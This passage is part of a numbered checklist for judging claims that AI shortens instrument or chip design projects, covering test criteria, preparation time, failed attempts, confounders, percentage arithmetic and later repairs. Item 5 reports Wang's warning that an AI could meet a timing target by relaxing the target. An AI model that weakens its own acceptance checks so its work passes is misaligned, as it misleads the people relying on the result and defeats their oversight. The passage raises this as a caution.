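5. Did the instrument have to meet the same requirements? A team can finish sooner by accepting a blurrier image or skipping a test. Wang warns that an AI could meet a chip's timing target by relaxing the target, so someone other than the designer, human or AI, should control the criteria for acceptance.

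6. Does the time include preparation and checking? Someone may have spent months building a simulator, generating training data or connecting the AI to the controls. If later projects can reuse that work, give one figure for the first project and another for the next.

7. How many attempts failed? The fastest of twenty projects says little about the average. Wang recommends keeping unfinished attempts in the results, since leaving them out makes any method look quicker.

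8. What else changed? More money, a better team, a reused design, an empty workshop or a fixed launch date can all shorten a project. The most convincing evidence would come from similar projects with and without AI, under the same conditions.

9. Is the figure a factor or a percentage? A speed-up factor S saves a fraction 1 − 1/S of the time. A factor of 1.7 therefore saves about 41 percent, and a factor of 10 saves 90 percent. Nothing can save more than 100 percent, so a claim of "300 percent faster" needs translating before anyone can use it.

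10. Did the time come back later? Wait until the instrument has been through commissioning and other people have used it. If a quick design leads to an extra round of repairs or a year of unreliable data, that time belongs in the total.
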